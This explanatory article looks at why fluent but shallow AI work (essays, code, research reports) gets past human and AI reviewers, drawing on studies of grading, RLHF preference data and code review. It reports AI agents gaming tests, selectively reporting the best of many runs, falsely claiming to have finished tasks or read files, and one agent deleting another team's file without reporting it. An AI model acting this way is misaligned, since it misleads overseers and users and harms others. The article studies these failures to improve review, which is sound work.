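# When fluent but shallow AI work passes human review

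## What fluent but shallow work is and why reviewers miss it

Fluent but shallow work is writing, code or research that reads well in every passage but fails as a whole. For example, an essay can have good paragraphs that don't support its conclusion, and a program can look tidy but not do its job. People produced such work long before AI, but large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can produce fluent text with almost no effort from the user. People now use them for essays, software and entire research reports, and someone has to judge whether the results are good.

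Polish means the qualities a reader can see passage by passage: fluent sentences, a confident tone, tidy formatting and a good length. Soundness means that, across the whole work, the argument follows, the code does its job and the evidence supports the claim. A deep error is a fault in soundness that nobody could see by reading any one passage alone. A wrong date is not a deep error, however much damage it does, because a reader can point to the line and check the date.

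*Beyond Readability*, a study of medical text for lay readers, separates local coherence (the explicit connection between neighbouring sentences) from global coherence (the logical organisation of the larger ideas). Local coherence is part of polish. Even global coherence is not enough for soundness, since a well-organised argument can still rest on evidence that does not support it.

A reviewer is anyone who judges a piece of work. Paid raters compare the answers of AI models for the companies that train them. Teachers mark essays, and maintainers decide which changes go into a shared program. Peer reviewers advise journals and conferences on what to publish. A reviewer can also be another AI model, instructed to score the work or flag its problems. Reviewers do not all see the same material. A maintainer can run the code, but *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and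 Shah, 2025) points out that journals and conferences mostly judge the final paper and only occasionally the code behind it. A reviewer's false positive rate is the share of unsound work that the reviewer approves.

### The best of 20

Suppose a researcher asks an AI system to find a change that raises a model's score on a test. The system tries 20 variants of a method. None has any real effect, but scores vary from run to run, so each variant's measured gain is noise with a standard deviation of one point. The system writes up the variant with the largest gain and leaves out the other 19.

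A single useless variant has an expected gain of zero. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is expected to be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported gain will typically be about 1.9 points. This figure grows slowly with the number of tries, from about 1.2 points for the best of 5 to 2.5 for the best of 100. A reader who assumes there was only one trial will be impressed, because a useless method gains 1.9 points or more in only about 3% of single trials. However, the best of 20 useless variants gains that much about 44% of the time. If the winning variant is run again, its expected gain is zero.

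Every sentence of the report can be true. The system ran the variant, the score rose by 1.9 points, and the code works. The conclusion fails because of how the 1.9 relates to the 20, a figure the report omits.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four coding agents (AI systems that write and run their own code) simulated data with no true effects and asked for a compelling finding. A single test fixed in advance would be statistically significant 5% of the time, but the agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time. Asking for something compelling presumably raised these rates. A researcher could avoid the problem by specifying the whole analysis beforehand, but Gunsilius and colleagues note that people don't typically use these agents that way. The agents also tried to correct for having run many tests, but this didn't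 fix their results because the set of tests they corrected for depended on the data.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in two open-source systems that carry research from the idea to the finished paper. Both systems choose which experiments to report using an internal score that draws on results from the test data, which researchers are supposed to hold back for a final check. Both favoured experiments with strong test results even when the training or validation results were weak.

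### Polish used to be evidence of care

Reviewers have had good reason to trust polished work. Good prose took time, and people who wrote carefully had often done the rest of the work carefully too. Economists call this a costly signal, after Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. In that model anyone can send the signal, but doing so takes able people less effort, so they are the ones who find it worth sending.

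Polish can be a useful cue for a reviewer in a hurry. For example, if 60 of 100 reports are sound, and 80% of the sound reports and 30% of the unsound ones are polished, then there are 48 polished sound reports and 12 polished unsound ones. A polished report is therefore sound with probability 48/60, or 0.80, while an unpolished report is sound with probability 12/40, or 0.30.

If AI polishes 95% of both the sound and the unsound reports, there are 57 polished sound reports and 38 polished unsound ones. The probability that a polished report is sound falls to 57/95, or 0.60. This is the same as the share of sound reports in the whole pile, so polish no longer helps a reviewer tell which reports are sound. A reviewer who has not adjusted still puts the probability at 0.80, which is 20 percentage points too high. If this reviewer approves everything that looks polished, the false positive rate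 rises from 30% (12 of 40) to 95% (38 of 40), even though the underlying work is no worse.

Those numbers are invented, but job applications show the same kind of collapse. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where bids in their sample ran from $30 to $250. Before LLMs, an application one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After LLMs spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring stopped predicting successful completion. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications carry no signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able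 fifth 14% more often.

Reviewers can adjust, at least in that market. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed the same site through the launch of a built-in AI letter writer in April 2023. Employers could not see who had used it, but the correlation between a tailored letter and a callback still fell by 52%. The drop appeared within the first month and was larger among experienced employers. Employers turned to workers' reputation scores, which summarise past work on the site.

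This is only partly encouraging. An employer finds out fairly soon whether a freelancer has finished the job, but somebody who approves the best-of-20 report may never hear that the gain was noise, and so has little to learn from. Adjusting also corrects only the overconfidence. A reviewer who correctly estimates that a polished report has a 0.60 chance of being sound still needs other evidence, as the employers did, to tell which 57 of the 95 are sound. Scientific publishing faces the same problem. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that more complex writing went with weaker papers among LLM-assisted preprints.

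### Ease of reading as a cue to truth

Polish also sways readers who have no beliefs about what it indicates. When a question is hard, people tend to answer an easier one without noticing, which psychologists call attribute substitution. Judging whether an argument is sound is hard, so a reader may instead judge whether it reads easily, which takes no effort.

*Processing of veracity cues* summarises an experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, who varied only how legible some factual statements were. Participants judged statements in black ink on white to be true more often than chance, whether or not they were true. They judged statements in yellow ink on white, which are hard to read, to be true at the chance rate. A harder font can even help people notice errors. People asked how many animals Moses took on the ark were more likely to notice that it should have been Noah when the question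 was hard to read.

The evidence is mixed, though. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* sets the Moses result beside a study in which people became better at identifying false health news after seeing a health infographic, which is easier to take in than a news story. Easy reading may free some attention for checking, but reviewers may not use it that way.

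AI text does seem to be easier to read. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) compared pairs of texts and found the AI-written one more readable about 70% of the time, though they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 81 people fluent summaries, some true and some fabricated. Without any added cue, the average ratings were 6.28 for the fabrications and 5.78 for the true summaries, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues call this the fluency trap. But their experiment varied the cues around the text, not its fluency, so it is better evidence that readers could not tell true summaries from fabricated ones than that fluency was the cause.

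AI reviewers have surface preferences too, but apparently different ones from people. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) covers 99,277 journal articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment. In many fields, ChatGPT's quality scores rose more with the length and linguistic complexity of the abstract than the experts' scores did. This is a correlation, and the expert scores were for departments, not single articles. If it holds up, AI reviewers favour text that is harder to read, unlike people, who favour easier text, though neither preference has much to do with soundness.

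### Checking relations costs more than checking passages

Even a reviewer who tries to check the work properly may not have time. Checking each claim in a 30-claim report on its own takes half an hour at a minute per claim. But a deep error lies in how claims fit together, and 30 claims form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, which would take more than seven hours at the same rate. Doubling the report to 60 claims doubles the single checks and roughly quadruples the pairs, to 1,770, and writers can now add length with almost no effort.

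Counting every pair of claims overstates the reviewer's work, because most pairs are unrelated and an experienced reviewer has a sense of which few matter. But someone still has to identify those few, and some faults appear only when three or four claims are considered together. Readers also find a contradiction harder to notice when the conflicting statements are not next to each other, according to earlier research cited in *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading*.

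Feng and Liu (2026) make a stronger claim in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, which discusses research in which a person sets the direction and AI agents do most of the searching, coding and drafting. They argue that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must first reconstruct what the author was trying to do and then check each step against that. The author gains that understanding by writing the script. Checking whether a statistical analysis suits the data also takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. On this view, AI replaces the work of producing with the work of inspecting, and reviewers skim when they are tired.

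Feng and Liu argue this without measurements, and it cannot be true of all work. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line if it is written in a suitable formal language, however long the proof took to find. Tests can run in seconds on a program that took days to write, though they only cover what somebody thought to test. The argument seems strongest for work like the best-of-20 report, where no mechanical check exists for whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

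### An omission leaves nothing to object to

A reviewer who checked all 435 pairs would still miss the problem with the best-of-20 report, because the report leaves out the other 19 runs. Reviewers mostly work by objecting to what they read, and no sentence in this report gives them anything to object to.

Consumer psychologists call a version of this omission neglect. People who judge a product from a partial description often form confident opinions, as if the description were complete. In a small experiment in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022), students read an advertisement that listed four good features of a pen, then rated those features and four important ones it had left out. The 19 students in a neutral mood seemed to assume the missing features were similar to the listed ones, rating them 5.1 out of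 7, compared with 5.8 for those listed. Expertise helps, according to earlier work the paper reviews, because experts already know what a description should include.

AI reviewers can be very bad at noticing what a text leaves out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on clinical notes of the kind that AI systems now draft from recorded consultations. Each judge had the transcript and was tested on whether it rated a flawed note below an intact copy of the same note. Guessing would give a score of 0.50. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact. The judge that Fox's own company uses in production scored 0.52 on omissions and 0.89 on the other flaws, a result the company had little incentive to look for.

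Earlier models had the same weakness. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document alongside a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Models that were near perfect at finding lines inserted into poems did far worse at identifying removed ones. Putting a placeholder in each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average. Those models are now well out of date, but the result fits what Fox and colleagues found later, since both methods gave the model something to look for. Fox and colleagues' judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, although this failed when the note restated the missing fact elsewhere.

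People may be less uneven in which errors they catch. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained errors the experimenters had planted. The physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, but only a quarter to a third of each.

A clinical judge can at least draw its list from the transcript. To do the same for the best-of-20 report, a reviewer needs the work records, which are the code, logs, data and discarded runs behind the report. A reviewer without them can still ask how many variants the system tried, but has to think of the question unprompted.

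### None of this requires deception

The best-of-20 report can mislead without any intent to deceive, since a 20-line script that runs every variant and prints the highest score would produce the same result. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that their agents can spoil the statistics just by inspecting the data and revising the analysis, without deliberately hunting for a good result. In one of their tests on real data, the agent GPT-6-Luna took explicit steps to restrain its own search, but it still settled on the same analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis gave a significant result.

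AI models also make plainly false statements about their work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI figures showing that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. That is a serious fault, but the false claim is a single sentence that a reviewer can disprove by running the program. A reviewer who searched the best-of-20 report for lies would find none.

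Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, base their argument on this separation. They set aside scheming, in which an AI system strategically pursues a hidden objective, and argue that AI-run safety research could still look compelling while containing undetected errors. They expect this on hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria and which people systematically misjudge. Judging what an experiment implies is often such a task. The criteria for "bus" are also hard to write down, but spotting a bus in a photograph doesn't count as hard to supervise because people get it right.

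### How a reviewer's verdict becomes training data

A mistaken approval can affect more than the work under review. Companies that train AI models collect reviewers' verdicts as preference data, which records which of two or more outputs a reviewer preferred. Typically a reviewer sees two answers to the same request and picks one. The pick alone does not show whether the reviewer chose the answer for its soundness or its polish.

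The company trains a second AI model, called a reward model, on these records to predict how highly people would rate an output. The reward model gives each output a score, and a standard formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater would prefer one output to the other. The company can then score any number of new outputs without asking people to rate them.

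In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model scores the outputs of the model being trained, and the training procedure adjusts that model to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Because the scores predict what reviewers would have liked, this process doesn't directly reward soundness.

A rater might compare two reports on the same 20 variants. The first reports a gain of 1.9 points. The second gives the same figure but adds that it was the best of 20 attempts and concludes that the method probably does nothing. The second report is the sound one, but it is also longer, more hedged and disappointing to read. If the rater picks the first, the preference data will contain one more example that favors leaving out the other 19 results.

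## Essays and written answers

Researchers were measuring how much presentation affects ratings long before anyone used ratings to train AI models. In the best-known experiment (Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, 1973), an actor posing as "Dr. Fox", an authority on the mathematics of game theory, lectured to psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. He knew nothing about game theory, and his talk consisted of meaningless words, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, reports that he gave the one-hour talk three times, to 55 people in total, with half an hour of discussion each time. In a questionnaire afterwards, the audiences described the lecture as clear and stimulating, and none of them had realised it was nonsense.

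The experiment had no control group, so nobody knows how the same audiences would have rated a real lecture, or a dull one. John Ware and Reed Williams made that comparison in 1975, varying both how expressive the lecturer was and how much content he covered. Their 207 students rated the lecture and took a 26-item test. According to the abstract, which Discover magazine reprints, students rated the expressive lectures higher, and the amount of content affected ratings only for the dull ones.

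Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several new groups of students and got the same high ratings. But they also asked the students whether they had learned anything, and the students thought they had only enjoyed the lecture. So some of the original effect may come from the questionnaire, because students can call a lecture stimulating without thinking it was true or useful.

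Armstrong tested something similar with written research. He had found that more prestigious management journals were harder to read, but they might cover harder subjects. So he rewrote the conclusions of four management articles with shorter sentences and plainer words, trying to keep the content the same. He also made harder versions of two of them. Thirty-two business school academics, most of whom had refereed for journals, each read one version of every passage and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. Averaged over the four passages, the easy versions scored 3.3 and the originals 4.1.

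Armstrong concluded that unclear writing impresses academics, but his results don't quite support this. The two harder versions scored slightly below the originals (3.6 against 3.9, and 4.1 against 4.3). The academics seem to have marked down prose that was plainer than they were used to, without giving extra credit for obscurity. Simplifying also meant cutting adverbs and adjectives, some of which may have been useful qualifications. Still, a change of style altered how people who judged research for a living viewed the research.

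### Nonsense essays and automated scoring

Programs have graded essays since the 1960s. The traditional ones measure features that tend to go with good writing, and weight them to match the scores that human graders gave to a large set of essays. They don't try to follow the argument. E-rater, which belongs to the American testing company ETS, judged vocabulary by how long and how rare the words were, and organisation and development by the number and length of paragraphs. These are reasonable proxies in ordinary essays, but a student can write long words and long paragraphs without having anything to say.

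In 2014 Les Perelman and three undergraduates, meeting weekly for four weeks, built a program to exploit this, called the BABEL generator. It takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical gibberish, such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) reports on 38 of its essays, which he submitted to ETS's practice site for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. All of them scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got the top score. He had made the essays longer by generating them in pairs and randomly interleaving the paragraphs. This does not seem to have hurt their scores, since 14 of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words.

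ETS responded with a filter, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018), that distinguished the generator's essays from real ones with 100% accuracy. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 real exam responses, and human graders had already given all 76 the lowest score or no score. Perelman replies that the filter solves a problem nobody had, because students can't run the generator during an exam, though they can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs. He adds that, without the filter, the updated e-rater still gave the generator's essays mostly 5s on some tasks.

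I think both sides have a point, but neither is really about human reviewers.

 

Cahill and colleagues note that people easily recognise these essays as nonsense, usually from a single sentence. Another ETS finding is closer to fluent but shallow work. On average, e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human graders did. The ETS researchers suggested that some students had memorised long passages at coaching schools. Such text is grammatical and well organised but somewhat off topic, so a human grader may mark it down where the program would not.

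### AI graders

Graders built on LLMs are harder to fool with padding. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested one that their company had built with GPT-5-series models. It scores short answers about how to handle situations such as a dispute between two leaders of a group project. They altered 545 real answers, averaging 54 words, without improving the content. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 out of 5, whereas the same change had raised an older system's scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but left scores essentially unchanged. Even random errors in 30% of the characters made little difference.

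The grader did slightly favour stock phrases. Adding a sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average score by 0.17 points. It penalised off-topic answers heavily, which is an improvement on e-rater. But Walsh and Ivan did not test relevant, well-written answers that gave bad advice, which would better test whether the grader can judge soundness.

In an experiment reported in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for Estonia's school-leaving exam, and an AI grader gave 19 of them the full 27 points. Human graders gave 764 real student essays an average of 13.95. The AI grader was more lenient, giving the student essays an average of 18.2, but that is still almost 9 points below what it gave nearly all the AI essays. No teacher graded the AI essays, so they may have been excellent,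 or they may just have had the features that an AI grader rewards.

### Admissions officers and suspected AI writing

Human graders do not always reward polish. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025 to an American master's programme in public policy. The programme forbids AI-written essays, but in 2025 a detector flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants as mainly AI-written.

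Five admissions officers each rated up to 100 of the essays, half of them AI-written according to the detector. Isley and colleagues used these ratings to calibrate an automated grader, which they then ran on the whole collection. The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers'. Essay quality rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, with large gains in grammar, style and clarity and smaller gains in substance, such as answering the question and showing leadership.

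In the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission among similar applicants. After also adjusting for essay quality, the difference was 2.6 points, presumably because better writing had offset some of it. These estimates are observational, so the applicants may have differed in ways that the adjustments missed.

Given one AI-written and one human-written essay, the officers would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time. They also gave lower scores to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after adjustment for the automated quality measures and for whether the detector had flagged the essay.

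This result shows that polished writing doesn't always persuade reviewers, but it doesn't show that the officers noticed weak arguments. The study relied on a detector's verdict about who wrote each essay and didn't check what the essays said. About a third of the essays that officers put on the AI side of the scale were human-written, according to the detector. Penalising suspected AI use can therefore hurt good human writers, and it doesn't catch shallow essays that sound human.

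### Confident answers with more errors

To measure whether raters miss errors, researchers first have to find the errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, using news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions written by models that are now very old. The raters were crowdworkers, all native English speakers with perfect approval records on earlier tasks.

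In the first experiment, one group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the request lowered it much less.

Hosking and colleagues checked the raters' attention by including some texts that answered a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factually accurate, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters formed a general impression early and let it influence their answers about specific errors.

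The second experiment varied the tone. A hidden instruction told the model to write either authoritatively, as if it were very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. Other instructions asked for very simple or very technical language. Crowdworkers, who were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, then checked the texts for seven kinds of error. They earned £0.60 per pair of texts, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair.

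To better estimate the true error rates, the researchers themselves carefully checked a subset of 300 examples for each kind of error. The table shows the share of texts in which each group found an error, excluding refusals.

| Tone | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents the request: crowdworkers | Misrepresents the request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
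| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The researchers found factual errors in about twice as many assertive texts as cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found them in less than a third as many. For every 100 texts in which the researchers found a factual error, crowdworkers flagged about 57 when the texts were cautious and about 9 when they were assertive.

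Tone may not explain the whole difference. The models wrote new text for each instruction, so the content changed too. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The mistakes in assertive texts may also have been harder to spot for reasons other than tone. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they say their own annotations are not strictly unbiased.

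Technical language had much less effect on the crowdworkers. They found factual errors in 5.1% of the simple texts and 4.4% of the technical ones, while the researchers found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. So in this experiment, the crowdworkers were not especially likely to miss errors in the technical texts.

Hosking and colleagues call their own annotations "expert", but they are language model researchers, not specialists in the news stories or recipes they checked. Their annotations probably differ from the crowdworkers' more because they took more care than because they knew more about the subject. Paying people to spend longer on checking might therefore help, although a specialist might well have found errors that both groups missed.

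Most of these mistakes are superficial. Self-contradiction is somewhat deeper, because a reader has to compare two passages to notice it. In texts written without any instruction about tone, the researchers found contradictions in 1.7% and the crowdworkers in 0.2%, but these numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. Still, crowdworkers who miss this many errors they could look up seem unlikely to do better at spotting a subtly flawed argument.

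### Convincing answers that agree with a mistaken user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested a harder choice, between a correct answer and a persuasive wrong one. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. For each, a user stated it and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed.

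To make the wrong answers convincing, the researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 answers for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. They did not select the correct answers this way. Five crowdworkers then compared each pair without access to the internet or other fact-checking tools.

People tended to prefer the correct answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder, as measured by the probability Claude 2 gave to the misconception being true. The researchers tried to make sure that every misconception was false, though they accept that a few may be true.

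The reward model used for Claude 2 showed a similar pattern. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than a persuasive wrong answer, but for the hardest group of misconceptions it scored the wrong answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction was a bare statement such as "I don't think that's right," it scored the persuasive wrong answer higher for 95% of the misconceptions.

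I would not read this as a measurement of polish alone.

The wrong answers differed from the correct ones in content, and only the wrong ones had been selected for persuasiveness. The crowdworkers did not hold the mistaken beliefs, which probably made them fairer judges than the user would have been. It is fairly encouraging that they usually chose the truth even though the selection favoured the wrong answers. But they were least reliable when they were least likely to know the answer already, which is when a reviewer's judgement matters most.

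### Good writing as part of quality

Raters are sometimes right to reward good writing. Spelling matters in a language exam, although Walsh and Ivan had good reason to ignore it in a test of judgement. Clear presentation can also help people learn. In the 1975 lecture experiment, students who saw the expressive lectures did better on the test, so those lectures partly deserved their higher ratings.

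This reply works for overall scores, but not for narrower questions. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether a text contained a factual error, which doesn't depend on how confident the text sounds. Likewise, Armstrong asked how competent the research was rather than how well it was written.

The reply also assumes that polish adds to a score without making faults harder to see. Suppose reviewers approve 70% of sound essays and 40% of unsound ones when the writing is rough. If polish only added to the score, it might raise these rates to 90% and 60%, leaving the gap at 30 percentage points. If it also made faults harder to see, the rates might rise to 90% and 80%. The gap would then shrink to 10 points, and reviewers would be much worse at telling sound essays from unsound ones.

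The 1975 lectures look more like the second case, because content stopped affecting the ratings once the lecturer was expressive. Another explanation is that expressive lectures may have scored so close to the top of the scale that extra content could hardly raise their ratings. An experimenter can guard against this by asking raters to choose between two versions, or by using a scale with more room at the top.

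Of the experiments above, only the 1975 one varied content and style separately. Armstrong and Walsh and Ivan tried to change the style while holding content fixed, which can show how much style adds to a score. But they did not compare sound and unsound versions of the same text, so they could not show whether style makes faults harder to notice. Hosking and colleagues let the content change and used their own error counts to account for it. Some public rankings of AI models adjust statistically for length and formatting. These adjustments have a related limit, because they can remove the average bonus for style without restoring a rater's ability to notice errors.

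For essays, a better test would need four versions of each text, combining a sound or unsound argument with polished or rough prose. Each rater would see only one version, and specialists would confirm beforehand that the argument holds in both sound versions and fails in both unsound ones. Confirming this is probably the hardest part, because editing an argument for clarity can expose or supply a missing step, which changes more than the style.

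## Code

A program, like an essay, can look polished, with clear names, helpful comments, a conventional layout and a report from its author that all the tests pass. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. Passing tests are better evidence than good prose, but they are still part of the polish if the reviewer knows only that they passed, and not which inputs they used.

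A sound program also gives correct results on untested inputs, fits the system around it, and is maintainable, meaning that other programmers can change it later without breaking it.

Suppose an app needs a function to split restaurant bills. According to the specification, the shares must add up to the total, and no two shares may differ by more than one cent. An AI system writes this:

```python
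def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    """Split a bill fairly and return each person's share in cents."""
    if people < 1:
        raise ValueError("A bill needs at least one person.")
    share = total_cents // people
    return [share] * people
```

It also writes three tests, all of which pass. They check that splitting 1,000 cents among 4 people gives 250 each, that splitting 900 among 3 gives 300 each, and that a bill for zero people produces an error.

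The `//` operator divides and drops the remainder, so splitting 1,000 cents among 3 people gives 333 each, and the restaurant is a cent short. The specification clearly covers this case, but dropping a remainder is not unusual, and each test is correct. To find the error by reading, a reviewer has to compare the division with the rule about the total, and perhaps notice that both bills in the tests divide evenly.

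Running the code makes the error easy to find, if somebody thinks of the right check. A script could pick totals at random, split each among three people and add up the shares. The function fails for two thirds of totals, so it has about a 1 in 59,000 chance of passing ten random tries. The script would not reveal that the app already had a bill-splitting function with a different rule for who pays the odd cent. Two screens could therefore show different shares for the same bill.

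### ChatGPT's answers to programming questions

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of how well programmers spot such errors. The researchers gave 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They found errors in 52% of its answers, by a strict standard that counted even one misused term. The model is long obsolete, but most of its errors were well hidden. Only 2% of the code errors were in syntax, which a computer rejects immediately, while 48% were faulty logic and 39% were misused or invented functions and libraries.

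Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones in the same format. On average, they rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21. But they preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time.

Kabir and colleagues asked the participants why they had missed errors. Seven cited logical, thorough and easy-to-read explanations. Six blamed their lack of expertise, although the researchers found no statistically significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missing errors. With so few participants, only a strong relation would have been significant.

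Ten of the 12 participants said that correctness was the main reason for their preferences, yet 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the study were wrong, so if participants had ignored correctness entirely, about 63% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been wrong. The numbers are too small to show that participants favoured wrong answers, but correctness doesn't seem to have influenced them much when they chose ChatGPT.

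The participants could run the code, and all of them ran some. But they had only 20 minutes and got through about five questions each, which works out to two minutes per answer, including the time to fill in the ratings. With so little time, being able to run the code was not much help.

### Passing the tests and being ready to merge

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared automatic test results with people's judgement of whether a change is ready to merge into an open-source program. METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of the changes and found none ready to merge. Common problems were missing tests, bad formatting and poor code quality. The tasks were big, with human solutions averaging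 over 500 lines.

The second study, METR (2026), was larger and used real maintainers. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects that scores a model by running tests on its code. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

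Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

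METR also applied a lower bar to check whether the 68% only meant that maintainers are fussy about details. A change passed if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. About 85% of the human changes reached roughly this level, but the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores. The comparison with people is not fair, because the models had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

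Maintainers could reject a change because it didn't resolve the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example verbose or contrary to the project's standards. The news site The Decoder points out that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style. This distinction matters because a reader can see that a change is verbose, so that part of the gap reflects a lack of polish. A change that passes the tests without fixing the bug is much closer to a deep error.

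METR's results imply a rough false positive rate for the tests. Suppose a model proposes 100 changes, 60 pass, and maintainers would merge 30 of those and none of the rest. Then 70 changes are unfit to merge and 30 of them passed, so a project that merged every passing change would have a false positive rate of 30/70, or 43%. The study can't give a similar figure for the maintainers, because nobody looked for errors in the changes they accepted.

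The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since. It was not obviously narrowing at the time, as the models' scores with maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference falls to 4.1 points a year for the leading models alone, with a standard error of 12.1.

### False claims of completion

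A coding agent usually finishes with a summary of what it did, and a busy user may read nothing else. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 current agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared each final report with the log of what the agent had done. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some of the files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, or roughly half of all runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything.

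Runs with such claims missed planted errors almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file. This difference is mostly the effect of skipping files, since an agent can hardly find a defect in a file it never opened. But the false claim makes the problem worse, because a user who knew about the gap could read the remaining files or ask the agent to review them.

AI developers test for dishonest reporting with impossible tasks, such as one that comes with two contradictory tests. The only honest outcome is to report failure, so a grader can recognise a false claim of success without judging the code. According to Anthropic figures that Bowkis and colleagues quote, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. The 29% mentioned earlier for GPT-5.5 isn't comparable, because it counts lies about having finished rather than attempts to cheat. Both figures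 are a poor guide to ordinary work. Bowkis and colleagues think these behaviours get worse as tasks get harder, and an impossible task is the extreme case.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures cheating on ordinary tasks, not all of them programming. Gray Swan, a security company that also sells private evaluations to AI developers, ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent freed the space by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

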